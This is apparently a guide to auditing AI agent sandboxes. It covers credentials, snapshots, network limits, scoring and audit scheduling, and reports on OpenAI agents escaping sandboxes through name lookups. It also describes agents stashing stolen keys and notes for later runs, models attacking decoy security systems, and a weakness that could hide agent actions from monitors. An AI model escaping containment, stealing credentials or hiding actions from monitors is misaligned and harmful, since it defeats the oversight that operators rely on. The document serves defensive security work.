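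| Snapshots | A saved disk or memory image contains both | List snapshots and backups; restore one without network access and search it | A deletion record or expiry date for every copy |
| Teardown | Copies remain in mounts, shared stores or detached disks | List the remaining sandboxes and disks; search the host | The sandbox and its disks are gone; no match on the host |
| Revocation | A copied token still works; a copied file is still readable | Send a harmless request with the old token, then with its replacement | The provider refuses the old token and accepts the new one |

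**Building the image.** An image is the template from which a container starts. It consists of layers, each recording the changes from one build step. If one step copies in a token and the next deletes it, the token doesn't appear in the finished container but remains in the earlier layer. Anyone with the image could have copied the token, so the developer should replace it and rebuild using the build tool's option for temporary secrets.

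**Using and logging.** When the agent reads `orders.csv`, the contents it reads normally go to the model's provider as part of the conversation. Searching the sandbox won't find that copy, so the evidence has to come from the provider, such as its retention terms or a confirmation of deletion. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies, advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. A summary of customer complaints that the agent writes from the file may therefore need the same protection as the orders.

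An auditor who types a working token into a search command may leave another copy of it in the shell history or the log server's record of queries. Searching for the prefix of a dummy token avoids this. A plain text search can also miss compressed or encoded copies, so finding no match is useful evidence but doesn't prove that no copy exists.

A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox's disk, and sometimes of its memory. If a snapshot contains a customer file that someone later deletes from the sandbox, restoring the snapshot brings the file back. Every new sandbox started from that snapshot also contains the file.

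NSA and its partners recommend securely erasing a drive before reusing or retiring it, for example by overwriting it or destroying the key to its encrypted contents. Cloud customers usually can't overwrite the provider's drives, but they can encrypt each sandbox's storage with a separate key and destroy that key at teardown. The data then can't be recovered, even from backups encrypted with the same key, unless someone kept a copy of the key or of the unencrypted data.

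**Teardown and revocation.** Before deleting the sandbox, the developer should list the credentials it held and any that the agent created with them. For example, a GitHub token with enough permissions can add a new access key to a repository, and cancelling the token may leave that key working. Rotating a credential, which means replacing it with a new one, also requires cancelling the old one, because both work until then.

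Revoking a token makes every copy useless, including copies nobody knows about, but the shop can't cancel copies of a customer file. The best protection is therefore to keep the real file out of the sandbox. NSA and its partners recommend data masking, which replaces sensitive details with realistic invented ones. If the bug occurs when an address contains an accent, an invented address with an accent should reproduce it.

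### What official guidance requires

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has thirteen principles in five phases, from secure design to secure end of life. The code requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. Its operator must log system and user actions, and an organisation that retires the system must securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

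*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, turns the Code into a European standard with the same thirteen principles and almost the same wording. It sets a deadline of 30 September 2026 for national standards bodies to publish it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. A company would normally have to comply with the standard only if a contract or law required it.

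The UK government plans to update its Code to match the ETSI standard, and the trade association techUK expected this to happen soon (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, 2026). The published Code is still dated January 2025, but its wording is so similar to the standard's that an auditor can use either.

Neither document has a specific requirement for agent sandboxes. The closest requirement covers separate environments for developing and tuning models. The disposal rules apply when an organisation retires a model or system, or transfers data or a model to someone else. A team that creates and deletes sandboxes every day could reasonably conclude that it has retired nothing, and leave hundreds of snapshots behind. An auditor should still apply the disposal rules to each sandbox.

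The joint data guidance is also voluntary. In its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA only encourages organisations to review the guidance. The guidance covers six stages of data's lifecycle and focuses on unreliable suppliers, malicious changes to data and gradual changes in it, rather than on where an agent runs.

More recent guidance deals with agents directly. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes advice from agencies in five countries on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. Edwards doesn't list retirement, which the UK Code treats as a separate phase.

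NIST, the US standards institute, is developing control overlays that will adapt an existing catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays, two of which are for agents, one for single agents and one for groups. (US agencies have had to call AI "super intelligence" since a September 2026 executive order.) So far NIST has published only an annotated outline for predictive AI, so auditors have no agent overlay to apply.

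NIST is also working on how organisations should identify agents. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' credentials. Under the design principles that followed in October 2026, access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, with a record that the agent can't alter. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them.

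The official guidance most relevant to sandboxes is a set of ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices include single-use infrastructure where possible and a strict network allowlist behind a monitored gateway. After an incident, operators should check that logs, network limits and shutdown controls work before restarting any agents. The Russian technology site iXBT's *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026) adds that the response includes revoking credentials and rebuilding compromised environments.

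The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies' definition of a control incident leaves out actions caused by prompt injection, because the agencies count those actions as instructed. Prompt injection is the attack NVIDIA worries about most, and the same controls would still help against it.

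| Guidance | Status | Credentials and data | Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Voluntary | Short-lived injected secrets; regular rebuilding | Main subject |
| UK Code | Voluntary | Minimal permissions; logs; secure deletion | No specific requirement |
| ETSI standard | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it | Almost the same as the UK Code | No specific requirement |
| NSA and partners on data | Voluntary | Classification; masking; secure deletion | Mainly about the data itself |
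| NIST overlays for agents | Unfinished | Nothing to apply yet | Nothing to apply yet |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary | Minimal access; revocation; preserved evidence | Direct, mainly for training and evaluation |

None of these documents binds an ordinary company by itself, but the UK government warns that organisations may have data-protection obligations if an AI system uses personal data. The shop's real order file would count as personal data, so the shop could have a legal duty to limit and delete copies of it even if it follows no AI security code.

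### How long a stolen token works

A 90-day key stays usable for 129,600 minutes, 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute token. If a thief steals each one at a random point in its life, the key has 45 days left on average and the token has 7.5 minutes, which is the same ratio.

This doesn't make the key 8,640 times as dangerous. If half of thieves use a token within a minute of its creation and the other half wait a week, making the token short-lived prevents about half of the misuse. In the first round of the Stony Brook experiment, a 15-minute token issued at the moment of the leak would still have been valid when each Amazon key was first used.

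The damage also depends on the credential's permissions. A 15-minute token that can delete the shop's database is more dangerous than a 90-day key that can only read public documentation. If a 15-minute token can create other credentials, it can be used to make one that lasts for years.

Revocation also changes the comparison. If the shop notices a theft after two days and cancels the 90-day key, the thief could use it for 2,880 minutes. That is still 192 times as long as 15 minutes, but far less than the 8,640 times for a key that stays valid for all 90 days.

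Renewal can cancel much of the benefit of short-lived tokens. An agent that works for eight hours with 15-minute tokens needs 32 in a row, and an attacker who controls the agent throughout can use all of them. The broker that issues the tokens also needs its own authority, which may last much longer. An auditor can check that renewal works while the sandbox is running, then repeat the request with the same sandbox identity after teardown, when the broker should refuse it.

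A short credential lifetime helps most with forgotten copies. If someone finds a credential in last week's log or restores a month-old snapshot, a 15-minute token will have expired, but a 90-day key may still work. Short-lived tokens also make an old sandbox much less valuable to an attacker, even if nobody has cleared its caches.

Short lifetimes can also interrupt work. Docker warns that when credentials expire during long tasks, teams will be tempted to loosen controls until the agent works again. A one-hour token is reasonable for a task that takes most of an hour. It lasts only 1/2,160 as long as the 90-day key, so using it instead of a shorter-lived token sacrifices little protection against forgotten copies.

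### Whether disposable sandboxes solve the problem

A disposable sandbox keeps files from building up across tasks, provided that each new sandbox starts from a clean image. For a small job with no credentials or private data, this may be all the protection a team needs.

Deleting a sandbox doesn't remove copies of credentials and data stored outside it. A token may still be in a central log, or a customer file in a backup. OpenAI's agents, for example, used the shared package service to leave notes and stolen key material for later runs. Docker describes the agents as carrying authority and state across short-lived environments, and recommends controlling every place where they can leave lasting data.

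An auditor should therefore list everything the agent can write to that will outlast the sandbox. This usually includes mounted folders, package caches, Git branches and logs, and may also include support tickets or chat messages. Each needs an owner and a date by which its contents are deleted. To test the list, the auditor leaves a harmless marker in each place, deletes the sandbox and searches for the markers from a new one. A marker in the Git branch is expected, because the agent's work has to be saved somewhere. A marker in a package service suggests that a sandbox that is supposed to be clean can inherit content from an old one.

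Under the October practices, operators should use single-use infrastructure but also preserve environments as far as an investigation requires. They can do both only if someone can stop the automatic deletion in time. When an alert arrives, the team should cut the sandbox's network access and revoke its credentials, then copy its disk and memory to restricted storage before deleting it. Revoking the credentials first keeps working keys out of the evidence.

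Many incidents produce no alert in time. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, lists several long delays. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm one. Logs kept for 30 days would have expired in all three cases, and logs kept for 90 days would have expired in Google's. Anthropic didn't find an incident from January until August, so logs of it would have had to be kept even longer.

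The commentary also criticises the October practices for leaving identities and API tokens out of the layers that operators should monitor. The criticism is fair for credentials, because a provider's own log can show how someone used a stolen token after the sandbox was gone. However, ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the practices do refer to a separate report on protecting identity tokens.

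Keeping every disk for a year would preserve evidence, but it would also recreate the pile of secrets that disposable sandboxes are meant to prevent. A better approach is to keep detailed copies briefly and less sensitive records for longer. For each run, the team can record:

- the image's digest and the approved configuration
- the name, permissions and expiry time of each credential, but not its value
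- a checksum and owner for each sensitive file
- the network destinations, with secrets removed
- the times of teardown and revocation

A year is a reasonable starting point for these records because it would have covered all the delays above. Ordinary snapshots can expire within days, and incident copies can stay until the investigation ends. Official advice on this may change. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should support investigations of AI incidents, including what forensic evidence to cover.

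The auditor also needs to test the records separately, by picking a sandbox that the team deleted a month ago and asking which tokens it held, when they stopped working, which customer files entered it and where copies might remain. The team should be able to answer from its records and the provider's log, without restoring a snapshot. If it can't, the first fix is to save the list of credentials and files when each sandbox starts, because that information may be unavailable after teardown.

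## A complete audit, its findings and how often to repeat it

Suppose a software company runs its own coding-agent service for 60 developers. A developer describes a bug, and the service starts a small virtual machine, copies in the project, lets an agent work on a fix and returns a branch for review. The agent is allowed to contact GitHub and the company's package service, and a proxy on the host adds the credentials. The company assigns the first audit to a security engineer who did not build the service.

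### Before the first test

The auditor first gets written permission from the manager responsible for the service. They agree which machines and accounts the audit will cover, on which dates, and what is off limits, such as real exploits or customers' code. They also agree when the auditor should stop. For example, if a test opens real customer data, the auditor closes it, notes where it was and calls the manager.

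The owner can't authorize tests on other people's systems. Another team owns the package service and has agreed to one harmless upload. GitHub belongs to another company, so the auditor sends it only ordinary requests from test accounts. One member of the security monitoring team knows the audit dates and can prevent a false emergency. The rest of the team doesn't know the dates, so the audit also tests whether they notice anything.

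The auditor next lists the programs, images, mounts, destinations and credentials in use, working from the running hosts because documentation tends to describe the service as it was planned. In this case the auditor finds a second launch template (the settings the service uses to start each virtual machine). An older chat integration still uses it, so every check now has to cover both templates.

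The company has never written down an approved configuration, so the auditor drafts one, with a reason for each entry. The owner corrects and signs it before testing starts. If they wrote it afterwards, they would be tempted to approve whatever the tests had found.

Most tests run on a copy of the service that has the same image, templates and engine version but uses dummy credentials and an invented project. Running them there protects real work from a badly written test. But the copy can differ from production in ways nobody recorded, so the auditor compares the two configurations and repeats the safest tests in production.

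### Four failures

The auditor then works through the checks for files, network, credentials and host access. In the copy, a connection over IPv6 fails, but neither the firewall log nor the auditor's server has recorded the attempt, so the result is inconclusive. The auditor finds that the copy's network doesn't have IPv6 and repeats the request from a production sandbox. This time it reaches the server, because the production firewall has rules only for IPv4. This is the most serious fault in the service, and the audit would have missed it if the first result had been counted as a pass.

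| Group | Failure | Evidence | Severity | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | The older template lets agents change a shared folder of instructions | A marker written in one run appeared in the next | High | Developer of the chat integration | 2 days |
| Network | The firewall does not filter IPv6 | The auditor's server recorded a connection from a production sandbox | Critical | Network engineer | Same day |
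| Credentials | Agents can read the package service's password | The dummy password appeared among the copy's environment variables, and production sets the same variable | High | Package service administrator | Same day |
| Host | The virtual machine engine lacks a security fix | The installed version is older than the vendor's repaired release | Medium | Platform engineer | 7 days |

The auditor rates each fault alone, then raises the rating if another fault makes it more serious. The readable password would be medium by itself, since it opens only the package service. Its rating is higher because IPv6 is open, so an agent that followed an injected instruction could send the password anywhere. The missing engine fix is medium because nobody has published a working attack that uses the potential escape it addresses. The auditor would change that rating as soon as someone did.

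In a real report, each owner is a named person, because a finding assigned to a whole team can go unaddressed for a long time. The platform engineer owns the engine finding even though a vendor writes the fix. If an owner can't meet a deadline, the manager responsible for the service either stops the affected runs or accepts the risk in writing until a set date.

The report also lists the tests that passed, the software versions and anything the auditor did not test. Until the owners finish their repairs, anyone who reads the report can learn which escape paths are open, so only the people who need it should have it.

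### Cleanup, repair and retest

The auditor uses a list kept during the tests to delete the markers and test accounts, cancel the test tokens and shut down the receiving server. The auditor then searches for the audit's prefix to check whether anything remains, because a forgotten marker could look like a leak in the next audit.

The network engineer switches off IPv6 on the production hosts that afternoon. Later in the week, the engineer adds IPv6 rules to the template for new hosts so that they don't have the same fault, and checks other services built from that template. The package administrator issues a new password through the proxy and checks the service's log for unfamiliar logins, because the old password may have leaked before the audit.

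Someone other than the person who made each repair retests it in a newly started sandbox. They repeat the failed test and its positive control, then run one ordinary bug fix from start to finish. In this example, they find two problems. The chat integration no longer starts, because it used to save a status file in the folder that is now read-only. The old package password also still works, because the administrator created a new one without cancelling the old one. The developer moves the status file, but the credential finding stays open until the package service rejects the old password.

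### Scoring the service

A list of findings shows the owners what to repair, but it is hard to compare with last year's list or another product's. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* introduces an open scoring system for such comparisons. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores each from 0 to 4 for strength and from 0 to 3 for granularity.

Strength measures how hard a limit is to get around. A 0 means there is no limit, and a 1 means the agent's programs can ignore it. At 2, separate software enforces the limit, though an operator can change it. At 3, the kernel enforces it and nobody can loosen it during the session. A 4 means the protected thing is absent from the sandbox, as when a machine has no network device. Granularity measures how finely the limit works. A 1 is an on/off switch, a 2 is a list of what is allowed or refused, and a 3 is a rule that depends on the contents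 of each request.

The example service might score as follows, with strength before the point and granularity after it:

| Layer | Approved design | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 2. Resource limits | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 3. Filesystem boundary | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 4. Network boundary | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 5. Credential management | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 6. Action governance (limits on what the agent does with its access) | 2.3 | 2.3 |
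| 7. Observability and audit | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The network score drops to 1 because *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, the project's detailed scoring instructions, allows a score of at most 1 for any limit that the agent's programs can bypass.

The average strength falls from about 3.1 to 2.4. That is still above the 2.0 of a plainer sandbox with a strength of 2 on every layer, but the plainer sandbox has no layer that the agent can simply ignore. A manager who saw only the averages might think the example service was reasonably secure, even though it lets an agent read a password and send it to a stranger. The 3s and 4s at the top of the table don't prevent this, because the agent can send data out over IPv6 without defeating the virtual machine.

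The taxonomy therefore counts data theft as addressed only if the filesystem, network and credential layers each have a strength of at least 2. The plainer sandbox meets all three thresholds. The example service meets one, so it is rated "partial", but even that rating is too high because the password can already be sent out of the sandbox. georgebuilds warns that the most common setup, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, gives a false sense of security.

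The thresholds also have limits, because a layer can meet its threshold and still fail. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a commentary by the chief executive of the software company Coder, tries to score OpenAI's July environment from public statements but finds too little information for most layers. It scores the network boundary at about 2, which would have met the threshold, yet agents got through. The scores describe the kind of mechanism in use, so they don't fall when an engine lacks a security fix or a folder on the mount list has the wrong mode. Two of the four failures therefore don't show up in the table above.

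Published product scores need similar care. The taxonomy scores what a product can do when configured well, even if the default is weaker. georgebuilds gives Claude Code a 3 for compute isolation. Under the project's rules, a limit with an escape hatch scores at most 1, so a team should claim the 3 only if it has turned off the option to retry commands outside the sandbox. TechRadar adds that nearly every score in the collection comes from documentation rather than hands-on tests.

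The project also supplies `ast-probe`, a program that runs harmless tests inside a sandbox and produces the scores. A team can run it automatically to detect drift. Its network tests contact only well-known public addresses, so it would not find a path to an internal server or a way to reach other systems through a package service. It also can't detect monitoring that happens outside the sandbox. A changed score is a good reason to look closer, but the audit is still needed even if the scores stay the same.

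### At launch, after a change and on a schedule

The audit describes the service during one week. Repeating all of it every day would be expensive, so the company divides the work:

| When | What runs | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every launch | A forbidden write, a connection to an unlisted server over IPv4 and IPv6, a check that credentials are placeholders, and a positive control for each | The sandbox does not start |
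| After a change | Every check in the groups that the change could affect | The team reverses the change |
| On a schedule | The whole audit, beginning with a new inventory | Each finding gets an owner and a deadline |

The launch check has to finish in seconds, or developers will look for ways to skip it. The scheduled audit can take days. It also includes reviewing whether each entry in the approved configuration is still needed, which the launch check can't do because it treats that configuration as correct.

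NVIDIA advises organisations to validate their sandboxes regularly and to revisit its principles as new features come out, but it gives no interval. Seven kinds of change should trigger a check without waiting for the schedule:

| Trigger | Why an old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It may try paths that the old model ignored, or find flaws the old one couldn't | All four groups |
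| New image | It may contain different software or saved secrets | Files, credentials and host |
| New tool | It may run outside the sandbox or use its own connection | All four groups, for that tool |
| New mount | It may expose other projects or files that host programs run | Files |
| New allowlist entry | The destination may reach further or accept other people's accounts | Network and credentials |
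| New credential | It may allow more than the task needs | Credentials |
| New vendor | Its defaults differ, and each company may assume the other has tested them | The whole audit |

Small changes belong on the list because they can undo a limit elsewhere. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, documentation for an open-source project, treats adding a permitted host or a new hook as a change that should not break what the existing layers enforce. A tool also needs attention after approval. Anthropic points out that auditing a connector does not audit the data it loads, so a GitHub connector that passed review can still load a README with malicious instructions.

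Teams are most likely to overlook a new model as a reason to repeat the audit, because nothing in the sandbox has changed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes decoy tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests and the newer Astra in none. A team that changed from Astra to Sol could therefore see far more attempts in the same sandbox.

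A change to a better-behaved model also calls for a check if that model is more capable, because it can do more with an open path. Astra behaved better in those tests, but it is much more capable. OpenAI reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

Some changes, such as a vendor's automatic updates, happen without anyone in the company making them. To catch these, the launch check can record each component's version and treat an unexpected version as a trigger for another audit.

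### How long a fault stays hidden

Only a scheduled audit can find faults that triggers and launch checks miss. Let *T* be the number of days between audits and *d* the probability that an audit catches a given fault. Assume that faults begin at random times and last until someone finds them, and that *d* is the same at every audit and independent of earlier audits.

On average, a new fault waits *T*/2 days for the next audit. The average number of audits needed to catch it is 1/*d*, so after the first audit there are on average 1/*d* − 1 more waits of *T* days each. The mean time undetected is therefore:

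*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

If audits catch 80% of faults, 1/*d* is 1.25 and the part in brackets is 0.75. A lasting fault goes undetected for an average of 5.25 days with weekly audits and 22.5 days with audits every 30 days.

Some faults last much longer than the mean. With 30-day audits, one fault in 25 gets past two audits in a row and stays hidden for more than 60 days.

The formula also helps to choose between auditing more often and auditing more thoroughly. If the mean is 22.5 days, a perfect audit every 30 days would reduce it to 15, while an unchanged audit every 15 days would reduce it to 11.25, so auditing more often is the better choice. If audits catch only 30% of faults, the mean is 85 days. Halving the interval reduces it to 42.5 days, but doubling the detection rate to 60% reduces it to 35, so a weak audit is worth improving before running it more often.

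Nobody knows *d* in advance, but one way to estimate it is to have a colleague plant ten harmless faults in the test copy and count how many the auditor finds. If the auditor finds eight, the estimate is 0.8, but with so few faults the true value could plausibly be from about 0.44 to 0.97. With weekly audits, that range gives a mean delay of roughly 4 to 12 days. The planted faults also have to resemble real ones, which is hard to arrange for faults nobody has thought of.

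The assumption most likely to fail is that repeated audits are independent. Suppose an audit always catches 80% of the kinds of fault that occur and never catches the other 20%, perhaps because its script has no IPv6 test. Its detection rate is 0.8 on the first run, but every repetition misses the same faults, which stay open until something else reveals them. A launch check that runs the same script every day is the extreme case. To make repeated audits more independent, the company can change the auditor, the tools or the starting point.

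Many faults also come from releases, so they don't begin at random times. If the company audits on Monday morning and releases changes that afternoon, each new fault waits a full week for its first audit, and the mean delay rises from 5.25 to 8.75 days. If it releases changes just before the audit, the mean falls to 1.75 days. Changing the schedule this way takes little effort, and the shorter delay is another reason to check after each change.

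Some faults also disappear before an audit finds them. If an engineer opens a firewall for one day to solve a problem, a weekly audit has only about an 11% chance of catching it (1/7 × 0.8). Change records and network logs are better for finding such brief faults. The formula covers only the time until detection, so repair time is additional.

### OpenAI's recurring tests

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI decided to test its boundaries much more often. OpenAI's August technical report describes tools that use the company's own models to test its research environments regularly, including supporting services and configuration. OpenAI also planned automated probes to check that controls still worked, decoys to reveal intruders, and AI agents to attack its own systems continuously. Much of this was still in development.

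The escape through name lookups on 20 September came 33 days after OpenAI announced its new safeguards. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the August measures were insufficient. That is hard to dispute for the network controls, since OpenAI's safety case (its argument that the work was safe to run) had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

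Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the web proxy blocked the agent's direct request and that its first lookups timed out. The agent got an answer only after it extended its waiting time from 6 to 19 seconds. An audit script that stopped waiting after six seconds could have recorded the path as closed, although a server at the receiving end might have shown that it was open.

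During the pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigurations in OpenAI's own services. These let the agents escape, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate across boundaries that should have separated them. OpenAI made repairs before it resumed training.

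OpenAI was still finding the misconfigurations that an escape audit is meant to catch more than two months after the July break-in. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. That assurance is narrow because it doesn't rule out a route that takes effort to exploit, or one that the monitors would notice only after data had left.

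One of the flaws shows a limit of checking patch levels. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. Its developers had corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version at the time. An auditor who compared the installed version with the latest release would have passed it.

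The Straits Times also reports on a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The two organisations found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. In the example audit, a finding with an unverified fix would stay open until someone outside the repair team had retested it.

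Using frontier models as testers makes sense because they can try far more than a human team can, and their skills are similar to those of the agents the sandbox has to contain. But they may share those agents' blind spots, and a company that tests its own work decides what to publish. Outside reviewers such as METR and Redwood reduce both problems. A company with 60 developers doesn't need an audit on this scale, and the harmless tests at launch would be a good start.

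### Who can stop the work

In August, OpenAI set a rule that on-call teams should pause the activity behind a most-serious alert if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On 20 September, the monitoring raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and people were unsure whether to stop it themselves. According to Business Standard, someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement, five times as long as the August rule allowed.

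OpenAI's on-call staff had also let a run continue in June. The company's August technical report listed decision rights to clarify, including who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. The September delay suggests that OpenAI was right to list these but had not yet made them work under pressure.

The taxonomy wouldn't have revealed the problem. As TechRadar notes, it has no layer for what happens after containment fails, and its observability score doesn't measure how quickly an alert reaches a person. The commentary recommends automatic shutdown first, then a safety officer at each lab who can stop the work, and an outside body to audit both. What happened in September shows why labs need the officer even if they have an automatic stop.

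In the example company, the on-call engineer may stop any run, or the whole service, without asking anyone. Restarting after an escape requires a successful retest and approval from the manager responsible for the service. The auditor tests the stop rule by sending a forbidden request to the audit server at an unannounced time. The alert arrives in two minutes and the engineer reads it in five, but the run continues for another 40 minutes because the engineer doesn't know the rule and looks for a manager to approve the stop. The company adds the rule to the alert and repeats the drill a week later with someone else on call.

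The drill also has to confirm that stopping a run ends everything the run started. The auditor checks that the run's processes have ended, its network access has closed and its credentials no longer work. A stop button that closes only the agent's window could leave a background program running.

Some stops will be mistakes. Mistakenly stopping a bug fix loses perhaps an hour of the agent's work, a minor loss for the company. Stopping a large training run loses far more, so the people on call will feel more pressure to wait for certainty. Their employer therefore needs to settle the rule for when to stop a run before an alert comes. It also shouldn't penalise anyone for stopping a run that turns out to be harmless, or the next person will hesitate.
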